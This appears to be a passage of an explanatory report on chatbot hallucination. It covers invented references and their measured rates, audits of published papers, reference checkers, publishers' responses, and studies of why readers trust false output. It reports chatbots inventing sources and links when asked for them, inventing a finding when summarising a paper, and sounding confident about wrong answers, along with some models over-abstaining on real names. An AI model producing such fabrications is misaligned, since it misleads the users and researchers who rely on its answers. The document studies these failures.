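Kalavasis and colleagues prove that both goals become achievable for any countable collection of languages if the model also receives examples of false statements labelled as false. They suggest that feedback during post-training could play this role, since it shows the model what not to write. Their work is therefore a weak argument for tolerating hallucinations in a finished chatbot, which has usually had a great deal of such feedback. But this feedback can't cover every niche topic, because nobody will label every false claim about subjects such as village fairs.

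The two goals are also absolute, but a chatbot could omit a few obscure truths, or very occasionally write something false, and still be accurate and interesting. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) relaxes the first goal by letting a model err at a given rate. It proves that for every such rate, there is a collection of languages that an algorithm can generate at that rate but not at a lower one. It leaves open when a higher hallucination rate would allow more breadth, a tradeoff close to the one Parakhin took for granted.

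Experiments with temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, count against the simplest form of his claim. If hallucination and creativity were the same thing, lowering the temperature should reduce both. Fan and colleagues found that Opus 4.5 had an average hallucination rate of 60.0% at temperature 0 and 59.6% at temperature 1. GLM-4.7, a Chinese model, stayed between 77.1% and 77.5% at three temperatures. A lower temperature can make repeated answers more alike, so these models could lose variety without becoming more accurate.

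### A new recipe and an old one

Whether an invention is an error depends on the request, but Parakhin also treats invention as one habit that a developer must turn up or down everywhere. "Every October the village crowns an Eel King" is a false answer to a question about Little Tarrow's customs and a good answer to a request to make one up. Both the set of valid statements and a model's probabilities change with the prompt, so nothing in the mathematics prevents a chatbot from being inventive in one case and factual in the other.

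Some experiments suggest that models can make such distinctions. Claude 3.5 Haiku named a sport for the unknown Michael Batkin when completing a sentence, but declined when answering a user. The programming models that Dasu and colleagues tested refused many impossible requests and almost no possible ones. But the models in PhantomBench that abstained most on invented names also tended to abstain on common real ones, so caution can extend to questions that don't need it. None of these studies measured how well the models invent things when asked to.

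Recipes are a hard case because people often don't say whether they want existing recipes or new ones. Street's request for the best vegan air-fryer recipes could have meant ones that cooks already recommend or new ones that sound good. ChatGPT's unsourced recipes would have been fine if Street wanted new ones. Street's later request for sources made sense only for existing recipes, but ChatGPT invented links instead of explaining that the recipes were its own. Users can make clear which kind they want by asking at the start for either a new recipe or one from a named book or website.

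Even a new recipe contains facts. A cook may welcome an odd combination of chicken and plums, but the chicken still has to reach a safe temperature, and the chatbot shouldn't claim that a new dish has been popular in Little Tarrow since 1974. It has to invent some parts of the answer and get others right within the same paragraph, which is harder than being inventive or factual throughout.

A direct test would compare two versions of one model, before and after training to abstain. Researchers could ask each version a hundred times to invent a soup for the fair, then a hundred times for the village's traditional soup, which doesn't exist. They would count how many different soups the first request produced and how many of those recipes came with a false history. They would also count the false traditions produced by the second request. If Parakhin was right, training that reduced the false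 traditions would also reduce the number of new soups.

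## Invented references: how they are built and how common they are

A reference is useful only if the work exists, whereas an invented soup recipe may still be what the user wanted. Checking whether a work exists is also easier than checking most claims in a chatbot's prose. Researchers have therefore counted invented references on a far larger scale than invented memes or festivals.

### A review article that nobody wrote

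In a 2025 study, an AI system cited a nonexistent article called "Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions". It credited the article to Schleider, Abel and Weisz and placed it in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology* for 2022, volume 18, pages 351 to 378.

In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, published in *Nature*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) examine an invented reference part by part. The first author listed in the reference has published research on single-session interventions for teenagers, and the other two have written papers with the first. Some words in the title also appear in the titles of their real papers. The volume number is plausible for 2022, as are the page numbers for that volume. The DOI begins like those of other articles in the cited journal, but it leads nowhere.

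Other invented references have an identifier that works but belongs to a different paper. A paper accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, cited "Efficient few-shot learning with EFL" by Alex Wang and four others. The reference included a number from arXiv, an archive where researchers post papers, often before journal publication. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the number leads to a real paper with a different title and authors. Because arXiv numbers papers by year, month and a running count, almost any number in the right range belongs to some paper. DOIs can mislead in the same way. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (Linardon, Jarman and colleagues, 2025) examined 33 invented references from GPT-4o with DOIs. In 21 cases the DOI led to an unrelated article, and in 12 it didn't work.

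A model can easily imitate the format of a reference because its training text contains millions of examples that list names, year, title, journal and pages in much the same order. It also learns which researchers write together and which words suit a journal. But, as with festival dates, no rule links a paper's title to its volume and page numbers, and for a little-cited paper these numbers may appear only a few times in the training text.

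GPT-4o's mistakes fit this explanation. Linardon and colleagues checked its references to 141 real works and found that 16% had the wrong title, 23% the wrong year, 30% the wrong volume and 38% the wrong DOI. If errors in the eight details they checked had been independent, about 10% of the references would have been entirely correct, but 55% were. GPT-4o apparently recalled some references almost whole and pieced others together.

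The real people credited in invented references also tend to be prominent. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that author names in invented references were less likely than those in real references to match any known author. When a name did match, that author had on average 69% more publications than authors in comparable real references. This is consistent with models drawing on names that appear often in their training text.

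### How often chatbots invent references

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) traces this research back to a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder, who had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 84 short literature reviews on 42 topics, then checked the 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%. Among the real references, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's contained substantive errors. Only about 26% of all GPT-3.5's references and 62% of GPT-4's were both real and free of such errors.

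Linardon and colleagues ran a similar test in June 2025. They asked GPT-4o for two reviews on each of three mental disorders, one general overview and one on digital treatments. It invented 35 of 176 references, or 19.9%, close to GPT-4's rate two years earlier. The rate was 6% for major depression, which is heavily studied, but 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder, the least studied of the three.

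These differences fit the argument about rare facts, but the study is small. It ran each of its six prompts only once, and references within one review aren't independent, so its statistical tests probably overstate how certain the result is. The effect of a narrower topic was also inconsistent. For binge eating disorder, GPT-4o invented 46% of references in the review of digital treatments and 17% in the overview, but for body dysmorphic disorder the narrower review had the lower rate (24% against 32%).

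Fabrication rates can also vary widely within a single specialty. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* reports a test of three models on the intensive care of brain conditions. The models fabricated 6.7% of their references on managing blood pressure after a brain haemorrhage and 50% on another topic, though each figure comes from only 30 references.

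Larger tests show how much the rate depends on what counts as invented. Naser collected 69,557 references from ten models in four fields and looked for each one in three databases. The best match received a score of roughly

S = 100 × (0.6T + 0.2A + 0.2Y)

where T is the similarity of the titles, A the overlap in authors and Y the agreement in year, each from 0 to 1. Naser's main results count every reference with a score below 80 as a hallucination. But when another model searched the web for 75 references with scores from 65 to 79, it found that 71 were real works. The main results therefore include many garbled references to real papers, and the looser threshold of 65 gives a better estimate of outright invention.

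| Model | Share of references scoring below 80 | Share scoring below 65 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

Haiku 4.5's rate is five times GPT-5-mini's at the strict threshold and about two and a half times at the looser one. OpenAI's small model improved greatly from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5-mini, but Haiku 4.5 did worse than Haiku 3.5 at both thresholds.

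By the strict threshold, the rate was 26.6% for AI and language processing, whose papers are mostly free online, and 50.1% for structural engineering, where many journals require a subscription. All ten models also did worse when Naser asked for recent works instead of foundational ones.

Naser also asked the models the same questions without requesting references, and none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal citation. Naser concludes that asking for references causes models to invent them. That may be true of formal references, but the test couldn't detect studies mentioned only in passing. For example, it would probably have missed the false AAAS study that ChatGPT described to Davis, who hadn't asked for a source.

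In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found much higher rates for some models. They tested 13 models on 40 areas of computer science. The share of references without a matching title ranged from 14.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B, with GPT-5 at 50.9%. Each prompt demanded exactly 10, 20 or 30 references, so a model that could not produce enough suitable papers had to invent some or give fewer than requested. A model's rate on one test is a poor guide to its rate on another task. Llama 4 Maverick's rate was 45.8% in this test, about four times its rate under Naser's looser threshold.

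The supposed year of publication made a large difference too. Among references dated 2000, 28% were invalid, compared with 99% of those dated 2025. The models can't have seen many papers from 2025 in training, but they still wrote references dated 2025.

Repeating a request helps separate real references from false ones, as Agrawal and colleagues found when they asked for a work's authors three times. In Naser's data, 89% of the references that a model gave in at least two of three attempts were real, compared with 29% of those it gave only once. This filter works best for famous papers, because a real but obscure paper may appear only once. Keeping only repeated references will therefore throw out some of the niche works a person was looking for.

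Although several of these studies appeared in 2026, they mostly tested models from 2025 or earlier, and none tested the leading models of late 2026. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that even systems that search the web invented 3% to 13% of the web addresses they cited.

### Two audits of published papers

These tests can't show how many invented references get published, because authors may remove them first. In May 2026, *The Lancet* published *Fabricated citations*, an audit by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) reports that the team took 125.6 million references from 2.47 million papers in the open-access part of PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical research. They kept the 97.1 million that had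 a PMID, a PubMed identifying number, and excluded the other 23%.

CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how a program then looked up each PMID and compared the record with the reference. The program filtered out likely false alarms among the mismatches and searched four databases for the remaining cited works. A work found under a different identifier counted as a reference error, and one found in none of the databases counted as fabricated.

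The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference. The share rose to one in 458 for 2025, and papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 reached one in 277. The system had a precision of 91%, so about 360 of the 4,046 are probably false alarms. Precision doesn't measure how many fabricated references the system missed.

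Zhao and colleagues arrived at a far larger number, 146,932 invented references in 2025. They examined 111 million references from the preprint archives arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social sciences), and from a 10% sample of recent PubMed Central papers. They searched for references by title, including those without an identifier. They removed websites and other non-academic sources, corrected titles that their software had misread, and searched Google Scholar for any titles still unmatched.

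A reference that still had no match might be an invention, a clerical error or an obscure report. Zhao and colleagues didn't try to classify each one. The unmatched share had been fairly stable until late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, so they treated that level as the ordinary error rate and counted only the excess. In simplified form, the number of invented references is

H = N × (u − u₀)

where N is the number of references, u the share without a match and u₀ the share before ChatGPT. If 1.2% of 100,000 references had no match and the earlier share was 0.9%, the estimate would be 300 inventions, though nobody could say which of the 1,200 unmatched references they were.

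The different periods and archives covered by the two totals don't explain the gap between them. For August 2025, Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 invented references in PubMed Central, twice what the *Lancet* audit found in the open-access part of that archive over more than three years. Their rate of 0.27% of references equals about 1,390 invented references per 10,000 papers, about 27 times the *Lancet* figure of 51.3 for the last quarter of 2025.

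Much of the gap probably comes from the PMID requirement. An invented paper has no PMID of its own, so the *Lancet* audit could count it only if the reference had acquired another paper's number. A commenter on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) suspects that publishers' or archives' software often adds these numbers by loose matching, and that the most blatant inventions are among the 23% of references that the audit excluded. The commenter found more than 300 suspicious papers by searching for references that list both a "J. Doe" and a "J. Smith" as authors. All the inventions in Zhao and colleagues' estimate would make up only about 1.2% of the excluded references, so the PMID requirement could account for nearly the whole gap.

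Zhao and colleagues' method could also overestimate inventions. The excess would grow if authors had begun to cite more works that databases don't yet cover, or if AI tools had reworded the titles of real papers while formatting a bibliography. However, the method allows for small differences in spelling, and the excess was larger in arXiv fields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44). This correlation is good evidence that AI contributed to the increase, but it can't distinguish invented papers from real ones with heavily altered titles.

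A smaller check by *Nature* and Grounded AI, a company that sells reference checks, found a much higher rate than the *Lancet* audit. Naddaf and Quill report that the company's software ranked more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by how suspicious they looked, and *Nature*'s journalists checked the top 100 by hand. Of those, 65 cited at least one work that didn't seem to exist. That is about 1.6% of the full sample, seven times the *Lancet* audit's share for 2025, and the true share could be higher because the journalists didn't check the rest. If 1.6% of the 7 million or so scholarly publications that year were affected, more than 110,000 would contain such a reference.

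Both large audits found that the increase became steep in mid-2024 and that most affected papers contain only a few invented references. In the *Lancet* audit, 91% of affected papers had one or two. An extreme exception was a paper on urinary surgery in which 18 of the 30 references the audit could check were invented. All 18 closely matched the paper's narrow topic.

### NeurIPS and other computer science conferences

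GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection tools, found the invented paper by "Alex Wang" when it checked papers from NeurIPS 2025. Ansari reports that GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers and that its staff reviewed what the software flagged. They found 100 invented references in 53 papers, about 1% of the total. Three to five expert reviewers had read each paper before the conference accepted it.

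Ansari judged 66 of the 100 references to be complete inventions and 27 to be mixtures of real and false details. In four, the main fault was an identifier that belonged to another paper. Two still contained placeholders, including one that credited a driving benchmark to "Firstname Lastname and Others". The last had a plausible title that might have come from a known researcher. The method assigned every reference a second category, which guaranteed what Ansari presents as a critical finding, that all the references combined more than one kind of failure.

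Naser found that only 6% of the references below the strict threshold had no detectable resemblance to a real work, which seems to contradict Ansari's 66%. But Naser's sample included real papers with garbled details, whereas GPTZero's staff had tried to remove references to genuine works from the sample Ansari used. An invented title can also share enough ordinary words with a real one to count as resembling it.

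Phantom references existed before chatbots. Xu and colleagues checked 56,381 papers from eight AI and security conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found 603 references they couldn't trace, plus 136 to real works with seriously wrong details. One security paper from 2022 cited a 2021 conference paper about a system called Heimdallr, but that conference's proceedings contain no such paper. On average, 0.89% of papers from 2020 to 2024 contained an invalid reference, compared with 1.61% in 2025. Some of the phantom references in recent papers are therefore probably human errors.

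The increase was steeper at three other computer science conferences. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) examined nearly 18,000 papers, and Naddaf and Quill report that the share with at least one potentially invented reference rose from about 0.3% in 2024 to 2.6% in 2025.

| Check | What it covered | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lancet* audit | 97.1 million references with a PMID, January 2023 to February 2026 | Mismatched identifier and no match in four databases | 4,046 references in 2,810 papers |
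| Zhao and colleagues | 111 million references in four archives, with or without an identifier | Unmatched titles above the level before ChatGPT | 146,932 references estimated for 2025 |
| *Nature* and Grounded AI | More than 4,000 publications from 2025 | Works not found by hand, among the 100 most suspicious publications | 65 publications |
| GPTZero | 4,841 papers at NeurIPS 2025 | References flagged by software and confirmed by staff | 100 references in 53 papers |
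| Xu and colleagues | 56,381 conference papers, 2020–2025 | Untraceable or seriously wrong references, confirmed by hand | 739 references in 604 papers |

### How an automatic checker works, and where it fails

The checker Xu and colleagues built first splits each reference into authors, title, year and publication. It looks for the title in its record of earlier searches, then in academic databases and finally on the web. If it finds nothing, a language model reads the reference again in case the software split it in the wrong place, and the search starts over.

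The checker then compares the cited title with the closest one it found. It uses the Levenshtein distance, the number of characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one title into the other. The resulting similarity score must be above 0.9, which allows roughly seven changes in an 80-character title, enough for a few typing errors or a different short word.

Among references in published papers, 0.4% scored 0.9 or less, mostly because of scanning errors and misprints. Real references vastly outnumber invented ones, so even this small share can produce more false alarms than correct detections. If one reference in 1,000 were invented, a checker that flagged every invented reference and 0.4% of the real ones would raise about four false alarms for each invention it found.

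Xu and colleagues flagged 2,530 references in their audit, but only 739 (29%) were invalid. Another 1,301 were to real works, and 490 were to websites or other non-academic sources. Sixteen research assistants needed about a month to sort them. In *Nature*'s check, 22 of the 100 most suspicious publications had genuine references, and 13 remained unclear. Some of the unclear ones cited regional journals in languages other than English. A reference to a small local journal can look invented because no large database covers the journal.

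Checkers that compare only titles also miss false references that pair a real title with the wrong authors, journal or identifier. The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac got a notification that a dental journal had cited his work, but the reference gave *Nature* as the publisher of a preprint he had never formally published, and the DOI didn't lead to the preprint. A careful checker has to confirm that the title, authors, journal, year and identifier all belong to the same work.

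Even then, it won't detect a content failure, because that requires reading the paper. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* cites a test in which a system checked for such failures almost perfectly when it could open the source, but was right only 66% to 80% of the time when the source was paywalled.

Chatbots are a poor substitute for a database search when checking whether references are valid. Xu and colleagues gave each of their 13 models 100 references, half of them invalid, and allowed the models to search the web. On average, the models judged 38% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The best, Baidu's ERNIE, got 56% by rejecting nearly everything, including 44 of the 50 valid references. A result so far below chance suggests the sample was misleading in some way, so the models may do better with ordinary references. Agrawal and colleagues got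 better results when they asked models about titles the models had suggested themselves.

### What publishers and arXiv do about them

Several publishers now check references before peer review. IOP Publishing uses Grounded AI's tool for all the journals it owns, and Frontiers has built its own, which flags possible reference problems in about 5% of manuscripts. GPTZero screened more than 700,000 references in submissions to the 2026 ICLR conference and sent 9,000 for manual checks. The organizers told *Nature* that they rejected every paper confirmed to contain an invented reference, but they wouldn't say how many.

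Publishers' penalties vary. According to Naddaf and Quill, Springer Nature withdraws submissions with invented references, while Wiley may ask authors to clarify minor problems. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it returns such papers to their authors and usually rejects them if more than a small proportion of the references are bad or if the bad ones seriously undermine the paper. One of its journals, the *Review of International Political Economy*, is stricter. Its co-editor Alison Johnston rejected about a quarter of some 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references, and she does not let the authors resubmit.

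arXiv has also tightened its rules. Authors who submit unchecked AI output, including invented references, now risk a one-year ban, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. Its ordinary moderation doesn't systematically check reference lists. Zhao and colleagues found that the papers arXiv rejected had 4.5 times the rate of invented references of those it accepted, but they estimate that 78.8% of all invented references still got through.

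It is unclear how well journals filter out invented references. Joe Shockman, Grounded AI's chief executive, told *Nature* that the company's tool flags about ten times as many problem references in submissions as in published work, which suggests that publishers catch most of them. But Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into print and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. Both findings could be right, because Zhao and colleagues followed only papers that a journal eventually published, not any that journals rejected over their references. Journals may be rejecting many of the worst papers but rarely removing invented references from the ones they accept.

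Publishers rarely act on invented references after a paper is published. At the time of the *Lancet* audit, 98.4% of the affected papers had received no correction or other response, according to a statement from the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the audit's authors works. In a commentary on the audit, the former journal editors Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara argue that a paper with an invented reference should be retracted, because its authors are responsible for everything in it. Topaz told Retraction Watch that a correction may be more proportionate when one or two false references are incidental to the findings.

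Topaz's position seems fairer for a laboratory study with one false reference in its introduction, if someone checks the rest of the list. It is harder to defend for a literature review, where the cited studies are the evidence. David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini, who study research ethics, argue that invented references in such work can amount to fabricated data. In the *Lancet* audit, review articles had a 57% higher rate of invented references than other papers.

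## Why readers do not notice

The reviewers who let invented references into print were experts in their fields. Someone who asks a chatbot about an obscure fair usually isn't an expert, and has to judge the answer largely by how it reads. That used to work fairly well, because a clear, well-organized page took time to write and few people spend that time on a subject they know nothing about. Good prose is no longer a sign of care, because a language model writes equally clearly whether or not its training text covered the subject.

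In April 2026 the researcher Sam Illingworth asked Claude to summarise a paper he had written with Kirsten Jack in 2018. Claude replied that the paper proved poetry boosts memory by 27%. *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026) explains that the 2018 paper analysed poems about environmental change from workshops with community groups in Manchester and Bristol. The 2018 paper did not study memory and does not contain the 27% figure. The summary also gave the wrong year. Illingworth says that nothing in the summary would have alerted him if the paper had been somebody else's.

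An exact figure like 27% can make a sentence seem checked. People who write "27%" rather than "about a quarter" have usually looked it up, but a model can produce an exact figure as easily as a vague one. Extra detail also gives a claim more ways to be false. Suppose a chatbot writes that the Little Tarrow fair has an eel race, and then adds that the record time is 48 seconds. The record makes the answer sound better informed, but it can be real only if the race is, so the two claims together can't be more likely to be true than the first alone.

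Personal experience can teach people to look for the wrong signs. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had come across hallucinations, and more than half of those named poor quality as the main sign. Looking for poor quality catches contradictions and nonsense, but it wouldn't have caught the 27%. People learn what a hallucination looks like from the ones they notice, which are mostly the poor-quality ones. One participant wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected."

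### An article its author could believe in

In 2023 someone contacted a journalist at *The Guardian* about an article the journalist couldn't remember writing, on a subject they had covered before. Further research found no trace of it. According to InsideHook's *ChatGPT Has Been Making Up Fake Articles by "The Guardian"*, ChatGPT had invented the reference when somebody asked it about the subject. Chris Moran, the newspaper's head of editorial innovation, said the article "seemed believable to the person who absolutely hadn't written it".

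Illingworth knew his one paper well enough to be sure, but a reporter who has written hundreds of articles can't rule out having written one more, and an ordinary reader has no memory of the subject to check against.

Readers who search for something a chatbot invented and find nothing still can't be sure it doesn't exist. Tobitt reports in *Generative AI and The Guardian* that when researchers and students asked the newspaper for articles ChatGPT had cited, staff searched the archives and even lists of deleted stories before concluding that the articles had never existed. Few outsiders could do the same. Moran worried that missing articles might feed conspiracy theories about their removal. If so, a failed search would strengthen the false belief that they had existed.

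How much a failed search counts for depends on how good the search is. If f is the share of such references that are invented, and s is the share of real ones that the search would find, then

P(invented | not found) = f / [f + (1 − f)(1 − s)]

Suppose 5% of references are invented. If a search finds 98% of real works, as a good database might for recent medical papers, a reference that doesn't turn up has about a 72% chance of being invented. If the search finds only 40%, which may be generous for parish newsletters, the chance is about 8%. On niche topics, failing to find a reference is therefore only weak evidence that it was invented.

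Moran advised reporters not to go back to the chatbot at that point, calling it "almost certainly an extremely bad move" to ask ChatGPT for something that Google couldn't find. If a search engine has nothing on a subject, the chatbot's training text may well have had little on it too.

### Only slightly better than guessing

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can judge from its text whether a model's answer is right. In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The study compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which was calculated from its token probabilities and not shown to participants. The table shows how well each measure separated right answers from wrong ones, given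 as AUC (0.5 is no better than guessing).

| Model and type of question | Model's confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, short trivia answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models had fairly useful information about which of their answers were doubtful, but their explanations conveyed hardly any of it to readers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers after seeing the model's choice. They agreed with the model 82% of the time across both of the study's experiments. When they disagreed, they were right in 33% of cases and the model was right in 39%.

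Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. People may be fooled less often in everyday use because fewer of the answers are wrong, but that would not make them better at spotting the wrong ones.

A much larger experiment, *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), found nearly the same thing with everyday questions. Each of 5,151 American chatbot users saw one screenshot of a conversation about plant care, physics or medicine. Half of the possible answers were wrong. One recommended watering a snake plant every day and keeping it in direct sunlight, and another gave five times the usual starting dose of a blood-pressure drug. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 on average and incorrect answers at 3.63.

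The researchers then told participants whether the answer had been right. Trust in the wrong answers fell sharply, and the gap in trust between right and wrong answers became more than twenty times as large as before. Participants cared about accuracy but had been unable to judge it from the answer alone.

Readers have done better in some experiments. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026), a brain-imaging study, 27 people judged 84% of 120 items correctly. They recognized between 86% and 91% of each kind of hallucination, so they must have scored below 84% on the genuine items, presumably because they mistook some for hallucinations. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) had 419 people rate answers that were genuine or contained a minor or major hallucination. On average, they rated the genuine answers as most truthful and those with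 major hallucinations as least truthful.

People can detect some inventions, particularly large ones, but a task about hallucinations may put them on their guard. It's hard to stay that suspicious in everyday use, where most statements are true. Suppose a reader catches 90% of false claims but also doubts 20% of true ones. If 5 claims in 100 are false, the reader will doubt 4 or 5 of those and 19 true ones, which is enough false alarms that most people would soon stop checking.

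Thinking longer about an answer may not help either, because the answer may contain no evidence of its error. In the fact-checking experiment in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), the time people took barely correlated with their accuracy (0.10). When they had help from a model or retrieved text, they were also fairly confident in their wrong judgments.

### Length, confident wording and links

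In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at telling whether it was right. The long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words and the short ones 24 to 34, while a third kind of response gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". The readers' AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

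Wording has a stronger effect on whether people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on answers beginning with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, so each probably comes from only about 25 judgments, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

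Readers understandably trust a chatbot's expressions of confidence, but these may have nothing to do with whether the answer is right. Warren and colleagues added a high or low confidence rating to some of their screenshots, regardless of whether the answer was correct. High ratings raised perceived accuracy by about 0.15 points, almost exactly as much as a correct answer did.

Links can make readers trust an AI answer more even when they are broken or invented, although a reader can check a link by following it. In an experiment with 4,927 Americans, Li and Aral (*Human Trust in AI Search*, 2025) showed people AI search results on nine subjects, such as gun control and inflation. Adding references increased trust and made people more willing to share the answer. It made no difference whether the links were valid, broken or invented.

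*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports a slightly more encouraging result. In the study, 303 people asked ChatGPT anything they liked and received answers with no citations, one or five. For some participants, the citations were random links taken from other people's questions. Citations increased trust, and five increased it no more than one did, but people trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones.

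The two findings may differ because a random link is easier to spot than an invented one. If you ask about the moon and the link is about mortgages, you can tell from the address alone that it's wrong. An invented reference is on the right subject, as Street's air-fryer links were, so you have to open it to check.

Participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment could see a source's address by moving the mouse over the citation number, but they did this for only 193 of 1,976 answers with citations, just under 10%. Those who did look tended to trust the answer less, though they may have looked because they already had doubts. When people checked random citations, they trusted the answer about as much as one with no citations.

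Links can still help. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers, but cautioned that junk or broken links would presumably not have this effect. A link is useful to readers who open it and find a real page, but others take it, like the 27%, as a sign that somebody must have checked.

### Does it help if the chatbot admits doubt?

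In September 2023, researchers gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions. Some participants also saw answers from Microsoft's chatbot, half of which were wrong, and could follow its links or search the web. On the questions the chatbot got wrong, people who saw its plain answer answered correctly about 33% of the time, compared with 65% for people who had no chatbot. They probably did worse because they relied on the chatbot's answer instead of searching. People with the chatbot searched the web for 19% of questions, compared with 93% for people without it.

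A third group saw a chatbot that began some of its answers with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but". They got 73% of all the questions right, compared with 64% for people who saw only plain answers and 74% for people with no chatbot. When the phrase was impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but", people got 68% right, which was not reliably better than with plain answers. Admitting doubt in the first person therefore undid most of the harm, but people would have done as well without the chatbot. A chatbot that was right more than half the time would compare better.

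Uncertain wording helps readers only if it appears on the answers the model is unsure of. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the cases in which the wording matched the model's confidence, and readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell readers which one is correct, but it does give those who can look elsewhere a reason to do so.

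More detailed signals have worked less well. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. One group saw each word shaded according to the model's uncertainty about it, and agreed with the model more. Another group saw a score for each step of the argument and did less checking of their own, apparently because they used the scores instead. Neither display reliably made people's answers more accurate.

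Li and Aral found that coloured highlighting lowered trust even when some of it marked high-confidence passages. People also disagree about what such signals mean. In interviews by Warren and colleagues, some took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the proportion of it that was right. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already double-checked the answer, so they didn't need to, which would make them less likely to catch errors in confident answers.

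### Trusting AI with lasagne

Even so, people don't believe everything a chatbot tells them. When Li and Aral showed people the same text as either an AI answer or an ordinary search result, people trusted it less as an AI answer. Participants in Warren and colleagues' study rated medical answers as less accurate than answers about plants or physics.

The invented *Guardian* article was plausible because it fitted what the journalist usually wrote. An Oxford experiment with recipes suggests that people are more wary when something fits less well. In *Would you trust an AI chef?* (2024), 201 people in the UK read two recipes for lasagne and two for a Negroni cocktail. One of each was traditional and the other unusual, such as a lasagne with bacon and tomato jam. Half believed that the recipes came from a cookbook and half that an AI had generated them, but everyone saw the same four recipes,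 which came from websites.

People trusted the instructions for traditional dishes equally whether or not they thought an AI had written them. They trusted the instructions for unusual dishes less when they thought an AI had written them. This makes sense, because a cook can compare a standard lasagne with others they have made but has to take the tomato jam on trust. The study suggests that people may assume someone has tested a cookbook recipe. The New Zealand food writer Tash McGill thought a generated recipe lacked that assurance.

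Despite this wariness, participants were no less willing to make the unusual dishes when they thought an AI had created them, and they expected the dishes to taste just as good. All four recipes were real, so the experiment tested the effect of a label, not whether people could spot a bad recipe. Someone who distrusts every unusual AI recipe will reject good ones along with bad ones. A label can also only help readers who see one, and the *Sun-Times* readers who asked librarians for nonexistent novels had seen them in a newspaper, with no mention of AI.

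### Seconds to write, an afternoon to look for

Librarians often do the checking that the first reader skipped. The UncommonWealth, the Library of Virginia's blog, describes a researcher who wanted a publication from the bibliography of an online article. ChatGPT had written the bibliography, and whoever posted the article had not said so. One of its three sources was real, but the one the researcher wanted did not exist. The magazine Prospect reported, when ChatGPT was new, that dismayed students were asking librarians for papers ChatGPT had invented. These accounts don't show how common such requests are.

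A chatbot produces a reference in seconds, but a librarian can take much longer to check it, especially if the work is invented and there is nothing to find that would end the search. If there are six catalogues to search at five minutes each, and a real work is equally likely to turn up first in any of them, finding it takes about 18 minutes on average. Searching for an invented work takes the full half hour, and the librarian still can't be certain that a seventh catalogue doesn't have it.

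Even routine checks take far longer than getting the answer. Illingworth estimates that opening a source and checking a figure takes about two minutes, and reading around it perhaps ten. At two minutes per claim, checking an answer with 20 claims takes 40 minutes. If 5% of claims are false, a reader finds one error, on average, in that time. If a better model gets only 1% wrong, finding each error takes 200 minutes. Illingworth thinks that people stop looking for mistakes as mistakes become rarer.

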